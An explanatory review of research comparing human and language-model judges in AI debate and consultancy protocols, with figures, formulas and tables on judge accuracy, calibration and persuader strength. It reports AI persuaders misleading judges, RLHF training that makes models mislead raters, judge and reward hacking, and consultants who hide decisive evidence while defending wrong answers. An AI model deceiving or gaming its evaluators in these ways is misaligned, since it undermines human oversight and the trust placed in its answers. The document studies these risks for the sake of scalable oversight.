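# Human and Model Judges Facing Persuasive AI Arguments

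## What is being compared, and what counts as being misled?

Human ratings shape much of the behaviour of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. If raters cannot tell good answers from bad ones, training favours answers that merely look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish the correctness of an answer, its approval by a human rater under time pressure, and the reward model's prediction of that approval. Training optimises the prediction, and in their experiments it raised people's approval of the answers with hardly any gain in correctness.

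Developers can instead have another language model do the rating, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The aim is to approximate human evaluation at a much lower cost, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review. Another attraction is consistency, since human judgements vary with fatigue and personal interpretation, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. But *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) characterises human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as the reverse. Random errors tend to cancel over thousands of ratings, but a bias shared by every copy of a judge remains, and a system in training can learn to exploit it.

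Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call this kind of exploitation judge hacking, whether the judge is a person or a model. There is good reason to expect it with model judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a model's verdict on an answer may not reflect whether the answer is correct, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observe that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task. Replacing people with models therefore protects training from persuasion only if models are harder to mislead. The choice between human and model judges matters beyond rating because human judgement also goes into curating training data, auditing finished systems and overseeing them in use, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues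 point out in *AI alignment is a human problem*.

### Debate and consultancy

Most experiments on the question use one of two protocols. One is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Suppose the judge must decide why the captain turns her ship back in a science-fiction story that the judge has not read. Answer A, the correct one, is that fuel was running low. Answer B is that she lost her nerve. The experimenter assigns one copy of a model to defend answer A and another to defend answer B, and lets both read the story. In their opening arguments, the debater for A quotes the engineer's report on the fuel tanks, and the debater for B quotes a line in which the captain's hands shake. Each can attack the other's argument in the next round, so the debater for A points out that the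 line comes after the ship has turned. After the last round, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

The truth prevails in this example because the misleading quotation was easy to expose. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they presented as an empirical claim that could fail in a given setting. In their original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters usually assign opposite answers because this tests the claim directly. If the side with the correct answer wins against any liar, honesty is the best strategy.

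The theoretical case for debate borrows from computational complexity theory. Let H be a judge that can check a statement quickly, and let q be the question. A single system that has to convince H must find one statement x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x), and the problems solvable in this way form the class NP. With an opponent, H must still accept x whatever reply y the opponent gives, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). If the two sides alternate for a number of turns that grows with the size of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP. In theory, a weak judge could therefore supervise much stronger debaters. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, and it requires the judge's reliability to be above some threshold. They doubted that people always meet this threshold, since people tend to assess arguments by whether the conclusion fits what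 they already believe. They also expected models to judge most debates, because human time is expensive, and suggested showing the same debates to human and model judges to see how closely they agree.

Consultancy is debate without the opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a baseline, to find out what the opponent contributes. In the example, a single consultant reads the story and defends an answer chosen by coin toss. The judge sees both answers and may question the consultant, but does not know whether the assigned answer is correct. A consultant assigned answer B can quote the shaking hands and leave out the fuel. Nobody will bring up the engineer's report unless the judge thinks to ask about the state of the ship. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that judges could receive as much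 argument and quotation per round as in a debate.

The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time for two reasons. The first is to make consultancy comparable to debate. A debate always contains one correct and one incorrect side, and assigning the consultant's side by coin toss gives the judge the same even odds. If the consultant were right nine times in ten, a judge could score 90% by always agreeing. The second reason is that Michael and colleagues designed consultancy to represent the worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true from false and the model has become good at sounding truthful about both.

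Because a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, the consultant is often wrong. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate to beat. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues for letting the consultant choose its own answer, provided that training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Outside the laboratory, people mostly consult systems that are usually but not always right, which is the situation *Confirmation bias* (2025) addresses. Trusting such a system may serve a judge well, even if the same trust would ruin the judge's score when a coin toss decides the consultant's answer.

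### Measures of judging

Persuasiveness is the share of questions on which judges choose the answer that a persuader defends. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measure it as a win rate. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, they have debaters swap sides, and they average the results. From many such matches they compute Elo ratings, the skill scores used in chess, on which a lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of about 64%. Both measures can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so neither is enough to determine whether a judge was misled. A debater may win often by explaining the truth well.

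Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer, so measuring it requires an answer key. In consultancy, it averages over consultants who defend the right answer and those who defend the wrong one. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) evaluate protocols from the persuader's side, using an agent score difference that measures how far a protocol rewards truth-telling over deception.

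Judges may reach a high final accuracy without any help from the arguments, so experimenters also need to measure their unaided accuracy. Kenton and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, do this in a separate condition, where a judge answers the question with no persuader present. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ask each judge for an answer before and after the session, as do Carro and colleagues. Asking twice may lead judges to defend their first answer, but it lets experimenters see which answers changed and in which direction, which they can't see with a separate condition.

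A harmful reversal is a move from a correct answer to a wrong one. The rate of harmful reversals depends on the denominator. Rahman and colleagues report it both as a share of all sessions and as a share of initially correct answers, and the second figure is always at least as large. The choice of denominator can change which judge looks better. The table gives invented counts for two judges answering 100 questions each, with starting and final totals close to those that Carro and colleagues report for one model judge and for people.

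| | Judge M | Judge P |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the arguments | 85 | 41 |
| Moved from correct to wrong | 9 | 8 |
| Moved from wrong to correct | 3 | 25 |
| Correct after the arguments | 79 | 58 |
| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | −6 | +17 |
| Harmful reversals, share of initially correct answers | 10.6% | 19.5% |

Judge M is still 21 points more accurate than Judge P after hearing the arguments, although they lowered its accuracy and greatly raised Judge P's. Judge P has slightly fewer harmful reversals per 100 questions, but nearly twice as many per correct starting answer. These differences arise partly because Judge M started with 85 correct answers it could lose and only 15 wrong ones it could fix. Judge M is the better choice for someone who needs correct answers, and is best asked before it hears any arguments. Judge P's results are more useful for studying whether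 debate helps a judge find the truth. Calling one judge "more accurate" or "more easily misled" than another is therefore not very informative unless the measure is specified.

Accuracy also does not show whether a judge is too trusting or unable to tell good arguments from bad. Suppose one judge in a consultancy accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, while a more sceptical judge accepts 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. When the consultant is right half the time, both judges are 65% accurate, and both accept right answers 30 points more often than wrong ones, but the trusting judge accepts twice as many wrong answers. If the consultant is right 80% of the time, the trusting judge's accuracy rises to 80% and the sceptic's falls to 62%. A judge that accepts half of right answers and half of wrong ones has a deeper problem,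 because more caution will not help it tell good arguments from bad.

Some studies report different kinds of error separately. Wen and colleagues give the false positive rate, which is how often human raters accept wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) divides model judges' errors into endorsements of wrong answers and rejections of correct ones, and endorsements are the more common error in most of its comparisons. In a debate where each side is assigned an answer, a judge's readiness to agree does not directly lead it to accept more wrong answers, because agreeing with one side means rejecting the other. The judge can still lean towards whoever spoke last or at greater length.

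A judge is perfectly calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues measure expected calibration error by sorting judgements into bins ten percentage points wide and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The two measures can disagree. On balanced questions, a judge who always reports 50% has no calibration error but is useless, which the Brier score of 0.25 reflects. For oversight, a wrong answer given with 55% confidence does less harm than one given with 95%, because a supervisor can send the doubtful case to someone else.

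### Conditions for a fair comparison

To attribute a difference in results to whether the judges are humans or models, an experimenter would have to give both the same transcripts, time, and chance to ask questions, and match their prior knowledge, selection, and training.

A judge who asks questions changes what the persuader writes next, and therefore the transcript being judged. Khan and colleagues therefore included static versions of both protocols. In static debate, nobody interrupts the debaters. In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, questions the consultant, and a person reads the finished exchange and decides. They also capped transcripts at 900 words. One difference remained in how they ordered the debaters. Model judges assessed each debate twice, with the debaters in opposite orders, to offset a preference for one position, whereas the experimenters randomised the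 order for people.

Prior knowledge is harder to equalise. Using fiction helps with human judges. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the human judge began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer. But the stories came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and the experimenters warned that GPT-4 had probably seen them in training, so a model judge might draw on memory where a person could not. The problem is greater with factual claims about medicine or technology, since a model may have been trained on the relevant literature. Measuring each judge's unaided accuracy reveals this advantage but doesn't remove it. The gap in ability between judge and persuader also matters. Irving told Quanta Magazine, in *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that debaters need to be better than the judge, and that what "better" means depends on the task. A person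 and a small model may both be weaker than the same debater, but in different ways.

People also work under time constraints that have no exact counterpart in a model. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a reading question and ten for a computer program, and Rahman and colleagues' sessions averaged about eleven minutes. The nearest equivalent for a model is probably how much reasoning it may write before answering. If one kind of judge is rushed and the other can reason at length, that difference could produce a gap between them that has little to do with being human or artificial.

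The comparison also depends on which people and which models are judging, and the human judges have differed greatly between studies. Khan and colleagues trained 30 human judges and kept 21, selecting them by their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 participants, including 12 members of a university debate team, and their judges learned the correct answer after every session. Carro and colleagues took English speakers from Prolific, an online recruitment service, and had each participant judge a single debate. Model judges vary at least as much, and few have had any practice. Kenton and colleagues, who used models as stand-ins for people and tested no human judges, suspect that standard training prepares models to answer questions directly but leaves them unfamiliar with judging debates. Comparing practised people with unpractised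 models would mix the effect of practice with the difference between people and models.

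## Who judges better when the debaters can read a text the judge cannot?

A simple way to put a judge at a disadvantage is to ask about a story that only the persuaders can read. Michael and colleagues did this in a 2023 experiment, and Khan and colleagues adopted the approach a few months later. Both groups took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They kept only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but readers with unlimited time got right. The judge chose between the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had found most tempting.

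### Human judges with human and AI debaters

All the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were people. The participants took turns as persuaders and judges, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was the persuader in some of the 413 sessions. At every turn the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score for the session was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

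where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1. One who puts 90% on the correct answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25. The penalty for length was there to stop judges from prolonging a session until the debaters had quoted most of the story, and human debates ended with only 3.5% of the text revealed on average.

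When the debaters and consultants were human, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answer keys, so Michael and colleagues estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. Judges varied widely, and the two best made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them.

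With GPT-4 as the persuader, judges did no better with debate than with consultancy. They were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. These samples were too small to rule out a benefit as large as the one with human debaters. If the sessions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 points in favour of consultancy to about 10 points in favour of debate.

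GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies in which it defended the wrong answer, but in only 74% of those in which it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. An opponent adds little when the judge can already tell that the consultant is wrong. GPT-4 was also a weak opponent, since it quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Under the scoring rule above, the average judge would have scored better by stopping immediately at 50% than by completing a session with GPT-4.

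Michael and colleagues did not test all four conditions over the same period. They began collecting data in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June and the AI debaters in July, and the group of participants changed over those months. They ran partial checks for the effects of these changes. In earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues on the same dataset, debates of one or two turns had not helped human judges significantly. Those judges could skim the passage for 90 seconds, and Michael and colleagues explain the earlier result by suggesting that the judges may have learned more from skimming than from the debaters.

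### The 2024 comparison of people and models

Khan and colleagues posted the first large comparison of human and model judges in February 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. Every persuader was a language model. In the main comparison, the persuader was GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the whole story, typically about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

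Each debate had three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time. They were told to make an opening case, then attack the other side, then answer its criticisms. Each argument could have at most 150 words, while a consultant could use twice as many, as in Michael and colleagues' experiment. Both debaters received the same instructions, which did not identify the correct answer.

The judge could not open the story, so a debater could have invented a scene. To prevent this, Khan and colleagues added a tool that marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly, apart from punctuation and capital letters. Judges could believe any claim a debater made, but were instructed to trust only verified quotations. The accuracy of the model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, fell when persuaders had to argue without quotations and rose when they could only quote. The results therefore apply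 to disputes in which both sides can point to evidence that the judge knows is genuine.

The persuaders also used best-of-16 sampling. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments. A second copy, which could not see the story, read each candidate next to a stock reply in which the opponent merely insisted on being right, and estimated the probability that the debater's answer was correct. The candidate with the highest probability went into the transcript. GPT-4-Turbo was also the best model judge, so it judged arguments already selected to persuade it, while human judges read arguments selected to persuade a model. This probably hurts the model's score most in consultancy, where nobody counters a tailored falsehood, whereas in debate both sides benefit from the tailoring.

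Khan and colleagues hired fluent English speakers as human judges through Pareto, an annotation company, at $35 an hour. All 30 recruits spent a week on 24 easier questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each. In a second week they judged 24 hard questions without feedback. Khan and colleagues then kept 21 recruits, dropping the quarter with the lowest agreement and everyone whose explanations they rated low in quality. Before the test, these judges practised stating their confidence with an online calibration game and worked through several trial batches. The test phase lasted four weeks and produced 953 judgements on 47 questions, spread over static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy.

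### Final accuracy and gains

The table gives the accuracies that Khan and colleagues report for human judges and for GPT-4-Turbo, their best model judge, along with differences calculated from those accuracies.

| | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 60% | 48% |
| Accuracy in consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Accuracy in debate | 88% | 76% |
| Gain from consultancy (points) | +18 | +6 |
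| Gain from debate (points) | +28 | +28 |
| Debate minus consultancy (points) | +10 | +22 |

People's final accuracy was higher than the model's by 12 points in debate and 24 in consultancy. Debate improved both kinds of judge by 28 points, so people had the same lead before the debates as after them.

The human and model judges differ in consultancy. The model scored 54%, barely better than the 50% it would have scored by always believing the consultant. People scored 78% with the same kind of one-sided advice, although they too did much worse when the consultant defended the wrong answer. Adding an opponent raised the model's accuracy by more than twice as much as people's, mainly because the model did so badly without one.

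Khan and colleagues also use a third measure, the share of the performance gap recovered:

(accuracy with the protocol − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with the story − unaided accuracy)

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 62% of the gap between that score and its accuracy with neither the story nor a debate. Khan and colleagues did not test their human judges with the story. They cite 89% accuracy for earlier readers on the hard questions and expect it to be higher on the questions they selected. Debate closed 97% of the human gap if people would score 89% with the story, and 70% if they would score 100%. Either way, debate closed more of the gap for humans than for GPT-4-Turbo, partly because the humans had a smaller gap to begin with.

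Both the gains and the recovered share depend on the human unaided score, which is the least reliable number in the table. It comes from 480 judgements on a separate batch of 24 questions, because people who had already guessed at a question could not then judge a debate about it with fresh eyes. The model's unaided score comes from the test questions themselves. If the human judges tend to guess the same way on a given question, 480 judgements carry little more information than 24, and the standard error of the 60% could be as large as 10 points. Michael and colleagues' judges nearly always began close to 50%. If people would also have scored 50% on Khan and colleagues' test questions, their gain from debate would be 38 points, which is larger than the model's. The model's unaided 48% is about what guessing would produce, so there is no sign that GPT-4-Turbo remembered the stories from its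 training.

### How far the human lead can be trusted

The model's 76% accuracy also comes from only 47 test questions. Counting each question as an independent observation gives a standard error of about 6 points, so the humans' 12-point lead in debate could be considerably smaller or larger. Other results in the study make it unlikely that the lead is an accident of the sample. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored between 86% and 92% in static debate in the trial batches, which used other questions and several versions of GPT-4. On a larger set of 400 questions, majority voting raised the model's debate accuracy by 4 points and removed 19% of its errors, which implies that a single verdict was right about 79% of the time. A human lead of around 10 points is consistent with all of these results.

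The selection of judges is a bigger problem for the general claim that people judge better. Khan and colleagues avoided choosing judges by accuracy, because a real supervisor would have no answer key for hard questions. Instead, they dropped the recruits who agreed least. They later found that ranking recruits by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so they had dropped many of the least accurate people. The remaining 21 were trained and well paid, and had practised this exact task for weeks. An untrained person who reads a single debate might do much worse.

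The model judge had no comparable preparation. Placing four example debates with their correct answers in the prompt raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 6 points, half of the human lead in the main comparison, but Khan and colleagues did not test this on the questions used to compare the model with people. They also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, on 569 samples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. Training it to predict the correct answer made it as accurate as Claude 2.1, a stronger model from Anthropic, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it less accurate. Part of the human lead therefore probably comes from practice, but copying how people explain their verdicts would not necessarily make a model a better judge.

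Human judges had identical accuracy in interactive debate, where they could question the debaters between rounds, and static debate, where they read a finished transcript. They therefore kept their lead over the model judges even when, like the models, they could only read. Debate beat consultancy in both the static format (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). When GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions on the 400-question set, debate accuracy fell slightly for every model judge.

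### Confidence and pooled verdicts

Khan and colleagues' human judges stated their confidence in five-point steps, up to 95%. In debate they were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied, and their Brier scores were better than in consultancy. GPT-4-Turbo, judging the same transcripts, was overconfident in every protocol.

Human and model confidence were measured somewhat differently. The model's confidence came from the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B when it had to answer immediately, whereas its accuracy in the main comparison came from verdicts it reached after reasoning in writing. The human judges had trained for calibration and could not enter 100% even when they were certain. Michael and colleagues' participants, who had no such ceiling, were overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90% sure, so underconfidence is not a general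 trait of human judges.

Even so, the human judges' confidence helped separate more reliable verdicts from less reliable ones. In static debate, discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. If their overall accuracy in that format was 88%, they were right on about 77% of the discarded questions, so an overseer could have sent those questions to someone else and trusted the remaining verdicts. When Khan and colleagues applied the same procedure to the model, debate still beat consultancy at every cut-off, but the model's most confident verdicts were not especially accurate, above all in consultancy.

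Pooling several verdicts on the same question helped people more than it helped the model. When Khan and colleagues summed different people's confidence in each answer and chose the one with the higher total, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. GPT-4-Turbo gained 4 points from three votes, and further votes added nothing. In consultancy, voting lowered the model's accuracy by up to half a point.

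One likely reason is that people's mistakes differ more than those in repeated verdicts from one model. But the human votes also varied because Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for each person. Six judges of one question had read six different debates, and a debater who missed the decisive quotation in one might have found it in another. Khan and colleagues leave open how much of the improvement comes from the judges and how much from the debaters. Giving a model judge six different debates on each question would help to separate the two effects.

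### Stronger and weaker model judges

Khan and colleagues also gave the same GPT-4-Turbo transcripts on the 400 questions to model judges of different strength. Only the judge changes, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between people and models. Accuracy rose clearly with the strength of the judge in debate, where the judge reads two opposing cases, but hardly improved in consultancy, where it reads only one. In debate, the best judge recovered about 60% of the gap to its performance with the story. In consultancy, the share recovered shrank as judges got stronger, because stronger models do better when they have the story.

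Weaker judges also had trouble with longer debates. GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held up over as many as six. Model judges scored best after one or two rounds, but Khan and colleagues kept three so that each side had time to criticise and reply. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire during the trial batches, 44% said that more than three rounds would be useful. Khan and colleagues did not vary the number of rounds for people, so it is unknown whether longer debates would have made them more accurate.

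All the persuader and judge models in both studies have long been superseded. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* paired Claude Opus 4.6 as debater with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, all several generations newer than GPT-4-Turbo. The 12-point human lead is specific to GPT-4-Turbo around the start of 2024. Since better models were better judges of the same debates, a current model would probably score well above 76% on those old transcripts and might overtake the human judges. Either judge's score against current persuaders is harder to predict, because these persuaders can find better evidence for the truth and also make a better case for a falsehood.

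## Does a judge's accuracy rise or fall as the persuaders improve?

A judge's accuracy rises if AI persuaders improve mainly at defending right answers, and falls if they improve mainly at defending wrong ones. When Khan and colleagues varied the skill of their persuaders, a GPT-4-Turbo judge became more accurate as the debaters improved and less accurate as the consultants improved.

### How the experiment varied persuasiveness

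Khan and colleagues created persuaders of different strengths without retraining any model. They took four models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3) and varied how much selection and revision went into each argument. For selection, they used best-of-N sampling, with N ranging from 1 (no selection) to 32. For revision, a critic model reads the story and writes several comments on a draft argument, for example that it repeats a quotation or overlooks a better one. A scoring model picks the most helpful comment, and the debater rewrites the argument in response.

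Khan and colleagues ranked the 20 debaters in a Swiss-style tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar records. The four rounds took 40 matches, compared with 190 if every debater had faced every other. In each match, two debaters argued over 291 questions, then swapped answers and argued again, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They then fitted Elo ratings to the win rates, with plain Claude 2.1 set at zero.

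The choice of model had the largest effect on the ratings, and best-of-N helped more than critique and refinement. Choosing among 16 drafts let GPT-3.5-Turbo beat its own single-draft version 77% of the time, a lead of about 210 rating points. GPT-4-Turbo gained little beyond four drafts. Its 16-draft version won 53% of debates against its four-draft version and was level with its 32-draft version.

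A tournament like this ranks debaters but doesn't show whether they help the judge. To find out, Khan and colleagues had two copies of each debater argue against each other on 400 different questions. The copies are equally skilled, so if one side wins more often, the reason must be the answer it defends. The researchers also used best-of-N and critique to make many consultants. A consultant's win rate was the share of consultancies in which GPT-4-Turbo accepted its answer.

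### Rising accuracy in debate, falling accuracy in consultancy

Khan and colleagues found that when two copies of the same debater argued against each other, judge accuracy had a strong positive correlation with the debater's rating. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged these debates more accurately as the debaters improved, though GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three throughout. Debaters earned higher ratings when they defended correct answers than when they defended wrong ones, and the difference was larger for more persuasive debaters.

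In consultancy, the judge accepted the consultants' answers more often as N grew. Acceptance rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, so accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues added an artificial data point, at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy, when they drew a trend line through their results. That point is correct by definition, but part of the line's slope therefore comes from arithmetic rather than measurement.

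### The arithmetic of persuasion

Suppose a judge accepts a consultant's answer with probability a when it is right and with probability b when it is wrong. Each case occurs half the time, so

win rate = (a + b) / 2

accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

A consultant wins more often when the judge accepts more right answers or more wrong ones, but accepting more wrong answers lowers the judge's accuracy. If a consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the consultant's win rate is 75% and the judge's accuracy is 65%. If a better consultant raises the two acceptance rates to 95% and 80%, the win rate rises to 87.5% and accuracy falls to 57.5%. If the consultant always wins, the judge accepts every answer and is right 50% of the time.

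Accuracy falls whenever the consultant's win rate rises more for wrong answers than for right ones. A consultant that improved only at explaining right answers would raise both its overall win rate and the judge's accuracy, but only up to a point. If a consultant is wrong half the time, a highly accurate judge must reject its answer about half the time. Once the overall win rate passes 50%, accuracy cannot exceed 150% minus that rate, because the consultant can win at most 100% of the time when it is right. The ceiling is 75% when the consultant wins 75% of the time, and 60% when it wins 90% of the time.

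Khan and colleagues suggest that b rose faster in their experiment because models trained with RLHF already defend right answers well and wrong answers badly, so they have more room to improve at defending wrong ones. Sampling many drafts also gives the models more chances to find a deceptive approach that works.

Longer consultancies, however, made the model judge more accurate. As the exchange continued, for up to six rounds, both right and wrong consultants persuaded the judge less often. Since accuracy rose, the wrong consultants' success rate must have fallen more. Khan and colleagues suspect that the repeated questions made the judge less deferential.

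A debate judge cannot agree with everyone. When two copies of a debater argue, the judge's accuracy is simply the share of debates that the right side wins. Let R be the debater's Elo rating when it defends right answers and W its rating when it defends wrong ones. The expected accuracy is then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − R) / 400))

A gap of 100 points between R and W gives 64% accuracy, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. Accuracy depends only on the gap, so a debater can become much more persuasive without making the judge any more or less accurate. The table shows this with invented ratings.

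| | Rating with right answers (R) | Rating with wrong answers (W) | Gap | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debater | 50 | −50 | 100 | 64% |
| Improves equally on both sides | 250 | 150 | 100 | 64% |
| Improves more with right answers | 300 | 100 | 200 | 76% |
| Improves more with wrong answers | 225 | 175 | 50 | 57% |

All three improved debaters have an average rating 200 points above the original, but one leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged, one raises it by 12 percentage points and one lowers it by 7. Greater persuasiveness therefore helps a debate judge only if it widens the gap. By the same formula, GPT-4-Turbo's 76% accuracy in the main comparison corresponds to a gap of just under 200 points, and the human judges' 88% corresponds to nearly 350. The debaters came from the same model with the same optimisation in both cases, so the size of the gap depends on the judge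 as well as the debater.

The formula also implies that if the advantage of defending the right answer grows with a debater's rating, the judge's accuracy in debates between copies of that debater must grow too. Khan and colleagues measured the advantage and the accuracy on separate questions, which showed that the pattern extends beyond the tournament questions but does not explain why the advantage grew.

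### Why the right side gained more

One probable reason is the tool for verifying quotations. When Khan and colleagues took quotations away from best-of-16 persuaders, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy, because persuaders defending wrong answers could lie more easily. Accuracy was much higher when the judge saw only the quotations than when it also saw the arguments. The persuaders' own words therefore helped the wrong side, offsetting some of the benefit of seeing genuine passages from the story.

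Stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often invented passages or repeated themselves. A debater's rating depended more on the underlying model than on the optimisation method, so much of what the tournament measured was probably general ability, including the ability to find the decisive passage in a long story. Closer reading helps a debater more when the text supports its answer.

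This evidence helps only if the judge pays attention to it. Under Khan and colleagues' first instructions, the model judge trusted unverified quotations as much as verified ones. They rewrote the instructions and tested the judge on 150 questions by changing the labels on quotations. Accuracy was high when they marked the incorrect side's quotations as unverified and low when they marked the correct side's that way. Without the new instructions, a debater might have improved its rating by inventing evidence, and the gap might have narrowed.

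However, the comparison with and without quotations used persuaders of only one strength. It shows that verified quotations favour the right side, but not that they cause accuracy to rise as debaters improve. To establish that, an experimenter would have to repeat the whole tournament without quotations and see whether the upward trend disappeared.

Another likely reason is that debaters with the right answer had obvious weaknesses to fix. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one debate. In 67% of these debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, it had not responded adequately to its opponent. A more skilful debater would make fewer of these mistakes. Skill helps the judge less in consultancy,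 because a more skilful consultant defending the wrong answer would be better at hiding the key evidence. Judges' failure to get such a consultant to reveal that evidence was already the most common problem in consultancy, present in 74% of the errors.

The exchange between debaters also seems to matter. During best-of-16 sampling, GPT-4-Turbo scored candidate arguments for persuasiveness. Over successive rounds, its scores rose for the side defending the correct answer and fell for the other side. This suggests that falsehoods became harder to defend as the debate went on, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei predicted when they proposed debate.

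### Honest debaters and matching judges

Models' tendency to concede when assigned a wrong answer may also contribute to the gap. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded even when told not to. A concession reveals the correct answer to the judge, so it raises accuracy without making debate any better at exposing lies. Khan and colleagues therefore chose their prompts by the debaters' ratings rather than by judge accuracy, since a debater that concedes loses rating points. When they gave tips on deception to the debater assigned the wrong answer, accuracy rose, usually because that debater admitted its answer was wrong.

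Outright concessions probably do not explain the upward trend. If they did, accuracy would be highest with debaters that concede often, but those debaters tend to have low ratings. Selecting the most persuasive of 16 drafts should also remove most concessions, which would reduce the right side's advantage. Honesty could still have a subtler effect. If models argue better for what they believe, and stronger models more often work out the right answer, this advantage will grow with ability. The title finding of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) fits this explanation.

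The distinction matters because developers could train future debaters in ways that make them less honest. The trend could survive that change if judges favour the true answer because the evidence supports it. But if they favour it because current debaters argue half-heartedly for false answers, a model that lies willingly could reverse the trend. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that all their persuaders had a propensity for honesty from RLHF, and that debate might not work with deceptive models.

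The upward trend also depends partly on which model selects the arguments. In the main tournament, GPT-4-Turbo both scored the candidate arguments and judged the debates. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training, to select arguments for the same judge, accuracy fell and was less closely related to debater skill. The comparison is approximate because they assumed that each debater's rating stayed the same when the selector changed. Still, it suggests that debaters help a judge most when they optimise their arguments to persuade that particular judge.

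### The evidence from human judges

Both trends come from language models acting as judges. The consultancy experiment used only GPT-4-Turbo, and the debate experiment used three models. This is unclear from the abstract, which says that persuasive debaters improve "non-expert ability to identify the truth". Khan and colleagues use "non-expert" for both people and models.

Human judges did face persuaders of different strengths, but on a much smaller scale. In January 2024, after the main test, the human judges gave 519 verdicts on 32 new questions with two weaker persuaders. The table compares these persuaders with the one from the main test, using ratings averaged over the model judges.

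| Persuader | Elo rating with model judges | Human accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | 141 | 88% |
| Claude 2.1, best of 4 | 79 | lower than with any GPT-4 debater |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | −60 | about the same as with Claude 2.1 |

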